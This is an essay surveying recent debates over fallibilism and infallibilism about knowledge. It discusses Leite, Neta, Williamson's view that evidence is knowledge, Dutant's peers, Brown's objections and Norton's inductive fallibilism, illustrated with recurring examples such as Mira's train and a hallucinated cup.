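In *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, Leite (2024) follows G. E. Moore and J. L. Austin in trying to answer the sceptic without a philosophical theory. Suppose someone sees a bird through the window, and a sceptic says it might be stuffed. Leite says such worries "fall by the wayside" once we recognise that people can know things even if their evidence is compatible with error. He thinks science and ordinary life show this.

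Azzouni (2025), in *Use and mention*, doubts that fallibilism can easily be inferred from scientific practice. If it could, it would be strange that Newton was an infallibilist, as Azzouni thinks nearly every epistemologist was until after the Second World War. He also appeals to how people talk. "I know P but P could be false" sounds wrong to him, and he quotes Lewis in support.

But Azzouni thinks ordinary usage points in the other direction too. In an example from John Hawthorne, six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one book gives the right answer, Vienna. When people are asked which child knows what the capital is, they tend to pick the one with that book, even though she was merely lucky. Azzouni concludes that ordinary practice is too confusing to refute the sceptic without theory.

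In *What Are We Doing When We Are Doing Epistemology?*, Ram Neta points out that Azzouni has changed the subject from what a person's evidence leaves open to what her knowledge leaves open. Leite's fallibilism doesn't imply Azzouni's version, because what a person knows may rule out more than her evidence alone does. Mira's timetable is compatible with a departure at 10:47, but her knowledge that the train leaves at 10:42 is not. Neta accepts Leite's fallibilism and rejects Azzouni's version, and he suggests that Newton and the others may have rejected only Azzouni's version.

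Neta also tries to show that Hawthorne's lucky child doesn't support the version he rejects. He thinks knowledge has to be something a person can rely on, and that how reliable it has to be depends on what she needs it for. A child who has read the answer in a textbook can rely on it for a quiz. But if six diplomats had each picked a crumpled, handwritten note accusing a foreign leader of some crime, and only one note was true, hardly anyone would say that the diplomat with the true note knew about the crime.

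Suppose someone asks the child whether it's possible that Vienna isn't the capital. If she loses confidence and says yes, people will be less willing to say that she knows. But if the questioner obviously has no idea what he is talking about, and has heard that Austria is a province of Canada, she can reasonably say no. Neta argues that people's willingness to say that she knows rises and falls with her willingness to deny that she might be wrong. If so, even very generous uses of "know" don't show that a person can know something while it's still possible for her that it's false.

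Neta's distinction answers one of Azzouni's arguments. "I know P but P could be false" sounds odd, but that is no evidence against Leite's view, because Leite needn't say that P could be false once someone knows it. It is less clear that the distinction answers Lewis, who also asked fallibilists to listen to "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error," which is closer to Leite's own view. A fallibilist can reply that "eliminate" is also ambiguous. If eliminating a 10:47 departure takes evidence that entails it won't happen, Mira hasn't eliminated it. But if she knows that her train leaves at 10:42, she can deduce that it won't leave at 10:47 and, in that sense, eliminate the possibility.

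When Mira says "I might be wrong," she may mean that she could have had the same grounds and been mistaken. Or she may mean that, for her, it is still an open question when the train leaves. Only the second meaning conflicts with "I know when it leaves." Philosophers who think that people know a great deal and that every belief is fallible need the first meaning. If they said that every question was still open, they would be denying that anybody knows the answer to any of them. In everyday life, people seldom say that they might be wrong unless they have a real doubt, which is probably why Lewis heard the second meaning.

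## Infallibilism without scepticism, and knowledge without truth (2000 to 2026)

Leite and Neta distinguish what Mira's evidence rules out from what her knowledge rules out. In *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), Williamson removed this distinction by counting everything a person knows as part of her evidence. If Mira knows that her train leaves at 10:42, that fact is part of her evidence, so her evidence rules out every other time. On this view, knowledge excludes error, as Descartes thought, but people still know ordinary things.

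### Evidence as what a person knows

In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson argues that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows, or E = K for short. He starts from what people use evidence for. They use it to reject hypotheses that conflict with it, to find the hypothesis that best explains it, and to work out how probable a hypothesis is. Only something that can be true or false can be used in these ways. The fact that a suspect's fingerprints are on a knife may conflict with her story, but the knife itself doesn't. The evidence also has to be true, since false evidence would conflict with some true hypotheses and lead people to reject them. Finally, the person needs access to the evidence, and Williamson thinks the obvious kind of access is knowledge.

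On other theories, a person's evidence is how things seem to her or what she takes for granted. Williamson objects that a sufficiently consistent and blinkered Holocaust denier could then have excellent evidence. He thinks deniers plainly lack it, because the relevant evidence consists largely of publicly available historical facts.

As Climenhaga also pointed out, whatever is part of a person's evidence has a probability of 1 on that evidence. So if her evidence includes everything she knows, that evidence rules out her being wrong about any of it, and infallibilism follows. Climenhaga was willing to conclude that people know very little, whereas Williamson keeps ordinary knowledge and counts all of it as evidence.

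This probability measures how well a person's evidence supports a claim. Her credence, meaning how confident she is, may be higher or lower. If the departure board destroys Mira's knowledge that her train leaves at 10:42, that claim drops out of her evidence and its probability may fall below 1. Bayes' rule alone could never lower a probability from 1, but Williamson allows other changes because people can lose knowledge as well as gain it.

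It is less obvious how a probability could rise to 1. In 2014 the philosopher Jeffrey Dunn argued that Williamson's theory contradicts itself when someone learns something by an inference that isn't conclusive. For example, Mira wakes up, notices light coming through the curtains, and concludes that the sun has risen. With Dunn's numbers, the probabilities on her evidence are:

| | Light is coming through the curtains | The sun has risen |
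|---|---|---|
| Before she notices the light | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| When she has noticed it | 1 | 0.9 |
| When she has concluded that the sun has risen | 1 | 1 |

Dunn asked where the last 0.1 comes from, since Mira has looked at nothing new. Williamson answers in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence* that inference takes time and that people can learn things without new input. He might see a woman who looks vaguely familiar and realise only some minutes later that she was John's sister. Mira's evidence grows when she comes to know that the sun has risen, so there is no contradiction.

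Whether she comes to know it also depends on her circumstances. Someone who sees white smoke rise from the Sistine Chapel can learn that the cardinals have elected a pope. If a Swiss Guard had let off the smoke while they were still voting, the same reasoning would have given her a belief but not knowledge. This makes Williamson's account consistent, but it means the final step to 1 depends partly on facts she may never have considered.

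### The cup that isn't there

Suppose Mira sees a cup on the counter of the station café, and so knows that there is one. Suppose instead that the counter is empty and she has a hallucination that she can't tell apart from seeing a cup. (Williamson's own example is blood on a knife.) Many philosophers would say that she has the same evidence in both cases, because they seem the same to her. Williamson says that her evidence includes "there is a cup on the counter" only when she sees one. When she hallucinates, she doesn't know that there is a cup, so the claim isn't part of her evidence, although she thinks it is.

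The Stoics said that a cognitive impression could not come from what is not there, and that an attentive person could tell it from any other. Williamson keeps something like the first idea but gives up the second. Nothing inside Mira's mind marks the difference between the two cases, however closely she attends. He has even argued that someone can know something when her own evidence makes it very improbable that she knows it.

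This is a strange thing to say about evidence, which is supposed to guide people. Williamson replies that other theories have the same problem. He finds it harder to tell what is going on in his own mind than what is in front of him, so restricting evidence to what is in the mind wouldn't make it easier to identify. Checking one's evidence also takes time. An animal still searching its memory for a fact can't yet know that the fact isn't there, even if it isn't.

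Thomas Kelly objected that if E = K, someone who hallucinates a cup may have no evidence for her belief that there is a cup, even though this belief is surely more reasonable than one adopted on a whim. She could have some evidence if she knew that there *appears* to be a cup, but people who look at cups usually think about cups, not about appearances, and a young child may not be able to think about appearances at all.

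Williamson accepts this and gives a different explanation of why her belief is reasonable. She formed it by using her eyes as people do when they learn about cups, and this method normally produces knowledge. She was unlucky to be using it during a hallucination. He thinks her mind would even be defective if it did not lead her to believe in the cup. Animals need a lot of knowledge to hunt and to escape, and a mind that is open to gaining it will also form false beliefs when conditions are bad.

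### Dutant's peers

In *How to be an Infallibilist*, Dutant (2016) defends a similar view without relying on a theory of evidence. He calls two beliefs "peers" if they are alike in the respects that matter for knowledge, and says that a person knows something only if her belief has no false peers. For example, a man judges by eye that a pen is less than two inches long, and he is right. If the pen had been a tenth of an inch longer, he would have made the same judgment and been wrong, so he doesn't know.

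A belief's peers can include beliefs in other claims. Dutant imagines someone who tests whether a number is prime by adding up its digits and checking whether the total is prime. This method gives the right answer for 47, because 4 + 7 = 11, but the wrong answer for 49, because 4 + 9 = 13. His belief that 47 is prime could not have been false, but it isn't knowledge, because it has a false peer. Nadia's belief that 17 × 24 = 408 isn't knowledge either, because she would have believed Owen just as readily if he had said 398. Dutant's version therefore avoids the problem that necessary truths cause for the entailment definition.

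Kraft's test for infallibility counted every doppelgänger in the same brain state as Mira. Dutant thinks Descartes and Hume similarly assumed that beliefs which are alike from the inside are alike in every way that matters, and are therefore peers. A demon's victim would then have false peers of nearly all our beliefs, and we would know next to nothing. But beliefs can be alike in some respect without being peers. Nobody thinks, for example, that a belief is in danger because another belief held on the same day is false. A belief that comes from seeing a cup differs in its cause and surroundings from one that a demon produces. Dutant blames scepticism on Descartes and Hume's assumption and sees no need to give up infallibilism.

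Chance is harder for Dutant to deal with, because unlikely things can happen without a demon. The probability that twenty fair coins will all land heads is 1 in 1,048,576. Many people would say that they can know this won't happen, but that they can't know that a ticket will lose in a lottery of the same size. Dutant explains the difference by saying that beliefs about different tickets are all peers, and one of them is false. But when the coins land in an ordinary mixture of heads and tails, he says, the belief you would have formed if they had all landed heads is not a peer of your actual belief, because that outcome is less normal.

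This fits the common judgements, but it has an odd consequence. If someone is going to toss the twenty coins a great many times, it becomes normal for all twenty to land heads on some toss. An onlooker then can't know that they won't all land heads on the first toss. So whether she knows this can depend on whether anyone tosses the coins again tomorrow.

Dutant also has no independent test for which beliefs are peers. He identifies them partly from judgements about who knows what, and says his theory would fail if the resulting idea of a peer were too contrived. The theory is therefore better at explaining how knowledge could exclude error than at helping anyone recognise knowledge.

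### Fallible people, infallible knowledge

Williamson and Dutant can agree with Haack that people are liable to error, and can accept that eyesight, memory and reasoning are all fallible, while still denying that anyone has fallible *knowledge*. Mira's eyesight sometimes misleads her, but when it works, it puts her in a position she could not be in if there were no cup. The fact that it sometimes fails doesn't show that it leaves room for error when it works. HowTheLightGetsIn's speaker page for Williamson carries a remark praising fallibilism, which "gives us pause by reminding us we may be wrong". He can say this about thinkers and still be an infallibilist about what they know.

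A sceptic will ask how Mira can tell which position she is in. Williamson answers that if she sees the cup, she knows it is there, and may well know that she isn't hallucinating. She can't use this to prove to the sceptic that she sees it. But the sceptic can't infer from the possibility of a hallucination that she doesn't know, because the inference depends on the assumption that her evidence would be the same in both cases.

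If E = K is true, many beliefs about cups and trains are infallible in the sense that the believer's evidence entails them. Universal fallibilism is then false, though for a very different reason from Descartes's. Many philosophers accept Dutant's requirement and still call themselves fallibilists, because by "evidence" or "grounds" they mean something Mira could have had even if she were wrong. Dutant calls them Ecumenists and challenges them to explain why this narrower notion matters.

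### The dog and the birthday cake

Brown took up a challenge of this kind in *Fallibilism: Evidence and Knowledge* (2018), arguing that infallibilists can avoid scepticism only by making implausible claims about evidence. Her *Replies to Fratantonio and Lasonen-Aarnio; Goldberg; Greco; Kelp, Carter and Simion; Littlejohn* (2022) gives an example. A birthday cake is missing, the dog looks guilty, and the dog was near the cake. Someone who concludes that the dog ate the cake may well know it, but these facts don't entail it. An infallibilist who agrees that she knows it has to find evidence that does entail it, and the only candidate seems to be the conclusion itself. So the infallibilist must say that whatever a person knows is part of her evidence for itself.

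It sounds wrong to say that a known claim is evidence for itself. If a friend asks for evidence that the dog ate the cake, "the dog ate the cake" is no answer. Brown adds that if every known claim supports itself completely, it is hard to say that some known claims have better support than others. Yet the claim about the dog would have better support if there were crumbs on its nose.

Kelp and colleagues deny that infallibilists need to say this. They point out that, on the new infallibilism, a person's evidence depends partly on her surroundings. The fact that a speaker tells her something may not entail that it is true, but that fact combined with a sufficiently friendly environment may. Brown replies that even if speakers are generally reliable, it doesn't follow that this one is right. It would follow if every speaker were always right, but nobody lives in such an environment. Kelp and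 colleagues could make the environment friendly enough by adding that this speaker is right on this occasion, but then the conclusion is again being used as evidence for itself.

They also argue that fallibilists have the same difficulty, since any plausible theory will count what a person knows as part of her evidence. Brown answers that being part of someone's evidence is different from supporting a particular claim. The fact that a vaccine is safe can be evidence that its maker's shares will rise without being evidence that the vaccine is safe.

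Williamson accepts without embarrassment that known claims support themselves. On a standard definition, one claim is evidence for another if it raises the other's probability. Any claim with a probability below 1 has a higher probability given itself, so anything that is evidence at all is evidence for itself. Williamson (2022), in *Theorizing about evidence*, compares this with the argument "it is raining, therefore it is raining", which is valid although nobody would use it to persuade anyone.

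He also distrusts common sense about evidence. Suppose someone picks a whole number at random from 1 to 100, and a reliable source says that it is either 50 or an odd number below 50. Of those 26 numbers, 25 are odd, so this is excellent evidence that the number is odd. A second reliable source says that it is either 50 or an odd number above 50, which is equally good evidence that it is odd. But together the two reports prove that the number is 50, which people who think of evidence as weights on a scale would not expect.

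Brown would replace or supplement the standard definition. She thinks that one of the main uses of evidence is to give people a justification they didn't have before, and that no claim can do this for itself. She also says that Williamson may define "evidence" as a technical term, but then it is unclear how far infallibilists may appeal to ordinary speech. Infallibilists have emphasized how odd it sounds to say "I know, but I might be wrong."

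Williamson objects that Brown has no developed rival theory of support. She replies that a theory's defects are worth pointing out even before anyone has a better one. Self-support seems tolerable as a limiting case in a formal theory. But an infallibilist still needs a term for facts like the missing cake and the dog's guilty look, which a person can offer to someone who doesn't yet know that the dog is guilty. Those facts don't entail its guilt. If fallibilism about knowledge is a claim about evidence of that kind, Williamson has no reason to deny it.

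### Justification, deduction and weak evidence

Brown's other main objection uses the two cups again. Suppose Mira infers that there is something on the counter to drink from. If E = K, her evidence entails this when she sees the cup but not when she hallucinates it, so she seems better justified when she sees it. But many philosophers think she is equally justified in both cases. Some infallibilists reply that when she hallucinates she is merely *excused*, and that people confuse an excuse with a justification.

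Brown thinks this reply treats two kinds of mistake as one. A scientist whose data support a false hypothesis doesn't need an excuse for believing it, but someone who falls for a tempting fallacy does. Littlejohn defends the reply in *A justification for excuses*. As Brown describes his account, a person has an excuse if she responds as we would expect of someone judicious who handles risk well, and her reasoning doesn't show that she lacks these qualities. Brown objects that good people sometimes do bad things, and that a kind person's general kindness doesn't excuse a deliberately hurtful remark.

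Kelp and colleagues have a better answer. They argue that infallibilists about knowledge needn't say that only knowledge is justified. Infallibilists can say that Mira's belief in the hallucinated cup is justified because it comes from a good way of forming beliefs. This gives up the idea that justification always excludes error but keeps E = K.

Despite these difficulties, infallibilists have a simple account of long deductions, because premises with a probability of 1 carry no risk of error that could accumulate. Brown replies that closure fails anyway. In her example, a detective correctly deduces from things she knows that Polly is the thief. A trusted colleague then tells her that she has probably misjudged the evidence. Brown argues that the detective still knows the premises but no longer knows that Polly did it. Kelp and colleagues would amend closure so that it applies only when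 the person has no such reason for doubt. In a review of Brown's book, Aidan McGlynn (2019) wonders whether the colleague's remark could destroy the detective's knowledge of the conclusion while leaving her knowledge of all the premises intact.

Brown's other reply is harder to avoid. If knowledge requires being in no danger of error, as Dutant holds, then small dangers can add up over a long deduction even when every premise has a probability of 1. So assigning a probability of 1 to whatever people know isn't enough to preserve closure.

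Weak evidence against something a person knows causes a different problem. When the passenger mutters about erratic trains, Mira still knows that hers leaves at 10:42, so by E = K the probability that it leaves then is still exactly 1. A fallibilist can say, as Brown does, that the probability has dropped slightly, and that Mira should be a little less confident but still knows. Kelp and colleagues object that it would be odd for Mira to say, "This evidence is misleading, but I should be less confident because of it." Brown thinks this sounds odd because the word "misleading" suggests that one shouldn't be led by the evidence. Her account seems closer to how sensible people react to such a remark, however they would describe their reaction.

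### Knowledge as total control

Kvanvig doesn't think Williamson's view is really infallibilist, because it doesn't claim that people have the greatest possible assurance. As Salow reconstructs Kvanvig's own proposal, a person has knowledge in the ideal sense only if her abilities, and her use of them, *completely* explain why her belief is true. Mira's good eyesight only partly explains why she is right about the cup. It also matters that nobody has drugged her coffee, which she doesn't control. Kvanvig treats this ideal as the sceptic's conception of knowledge, and ordinary knowledge as coming close enough to it.

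The ideal has to be a recognisable version of what people do, or it won't tell us much about them. Perfect eyesight and perfect deduction are fairly easy to imagine, but perfect reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones is much harder, because such reasoning seems fallible by nature.

Kvanvig imagines a machine that draws every reasonable conclusion from its information and withdraws conclusions when new information counts against them. It concludes that all ravens are black if it has information about a hundred black ravens, but not if it also has information about a white one. He proposes that such reasoning never introduces an error if people use it only when their information is enough for the machine to answer every question.

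In Salow's counterexample, the world contains only a hundred black ravens and one white one. Someone who has seen the black ones concludes that all ravens are black, including the one she hasn't seen. She has made no mistake in her observations and has an answer to every question, but her conclusion is false.

Kvanvig assumes that every truth leaves traces that someone could find. Salow replies that an ideal reasoner may still form her belief before she finds them. For example, she might believe that all ravens are black just before she meets a white one. One could require that she already have all possible evidence, but then her reasoning would be nothing like ours. This is a serious problem for Mira's belief about Saturday's train, because if no ideal version of reasoning about the future excludes error, it is hard to say what Mira's actual reasoning approximates.

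Salow also doubts that the definition captures what a sceptic means. A clairvoyant might have a perfect power but also good reason to doubt that she has it, and we may then be inclined to say that she doesn't know what she believes through it. Followers of Williamson might say that when Mira sees a cup, she uses an ability that she doesn't use when she hallucinates one. If that ability cannot fail, her ordinary belief may already meet Kvanvig's ideal.

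Kyriacou would ask why a theory has to allow for ordinary knowledge at all. He charges fallibilists with reasoning in a circle when they assume that people know a great deal, and the charge also applies to Williamson and Dutant, who count it against a view if it leads to scepticism. Their other arguments, such as those about the uses of evidence and the man with the pen, show only what knowledge would be like, not that cases like the seen cup are common. Williamson's remark about hunting and escaping gives some reason to think such cases are common, although a sceptic can say that animals would do just as well with true beliefs that fall short of knowledge.

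### Norton's empty library

Norton thinks both sides have created problems for themselves by requiring knowledge to be true. In *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025), he argues that people can learn about contingent matters only through inductive support from experience. Such support leaves room for error by definition, since an argument that left none would be deductive. So nobody can be completely assured of a contingent truth. Norton imagines a Library of Truth that holds every contingent truth of which people are certain, and says it is empty.

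He then argues that a definition of knowledge should let us say *which* results of our best science are knowledge. He thinks we can't do this if knowledge has to be true, because we can only ever show that a result has very strong support. He therefore proposes to call a result knowledge if it has such support, whether or not it is true. Popper used the word in a similar way.

Norton illustrates the problem with a clock in a town square that shows noon. The clock may have stopped, so he checks another in a shop window, which also shows noon. But both may belong to a system that someone has set to noon for maintenance. He can keep collecting evidence, but no narrator will ever tell him that it really is noon, whereas Gettier stipulates what is true in his cases. Norton is not troubled by a man who reads a stopped clock at the right moment. In his view, the man is lucky, and better off than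 one whose good evidence leads him to a falsehood.

Norton says that such luck is common in science too. One of his examples is Sadi Carnot, who discovered founding principles of thermodynamics while working with the theory that heat is a fluid. Later physicists rejected that theory but kept and celebrated his result.

Norton's argument that nobody is ever assured of a contingent truth is too broad. "I exist" is contingent, and Mira doesn't need inductive support to rule out being wrong about it. Norton is mainly concerned with science, though, and could make an exception for such beliefs. He also says nothing against certainty in mathematics, so his fallibilism is narrower than universal fallibilism.

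His argument for dropping truth has a more important gap. As fallibilists about knowledge say, people can find out which results are true from very good evidence, without being certain of them. The library is empty only because Norton admits only certainties. If it admitted whatever people had excellent reason to think true, it would be full, though the librarians would occasionally have to remove a book that turned out to be false. Popper had warned against this kind of inference when he said that "true" can be useful even without a method for recognising truths.

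### Known but false

The phrase "known but false" is acceptable in some settings. A historian can describe sixteenth-century medical knowledge and include much that was wrong. Her readers will understand that she uses "knowledge" to mean what experts of the time accepted on what they took to be good grounds.

Norton's definition works much less well for what a particular person knows. Even if the train left at 10:47, the definition implies that Mira knew it would leave at 10:42, provided the timetable was strong enough evidence. She would more naturally say that she *thought* she knew. The definition also implies that she can know there is a cup on the counter when she is hallucinating one. And if Tom's notice about engineering work is as good evidence as her timetable, he can know that her train doesn't leave at 10:42 while she knows that it does.

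Calling someone knowledgeable would then no longer identify her as a reliable informant, and Hannon thinks identifying reliable informants is a central purpose of the concept of knowledge. Passengers told that Mira knows when the train leaves would have to ask, "She knows it, but is it true?"

Lotteries make the problem worse. If strong support is enough for knowledge, someone could know of every ticket in a million-ticket lottery that it will lose, including the one that wins. Norton avoids a contradiction by denying that strong support for each of these claims adds up to support for all of them together. But the same person could also know that exactly one of these million pieces of knowledge is false. Norton could raise the standard so that such odds aren't enough, but the same problem would arise with a larger lottery, and many scientific results surely have weaker support than those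 odds provide.

He would be equally content to stop using "knowledge" as a technical term and speak instead of beliefs that experience supports well. That is the better option for him, because it lets him say everything he wants to say about science, and most fallibilists would agree with it. He could also say that Mira had a good reason to believe the cup was there, without saying that she knew it.
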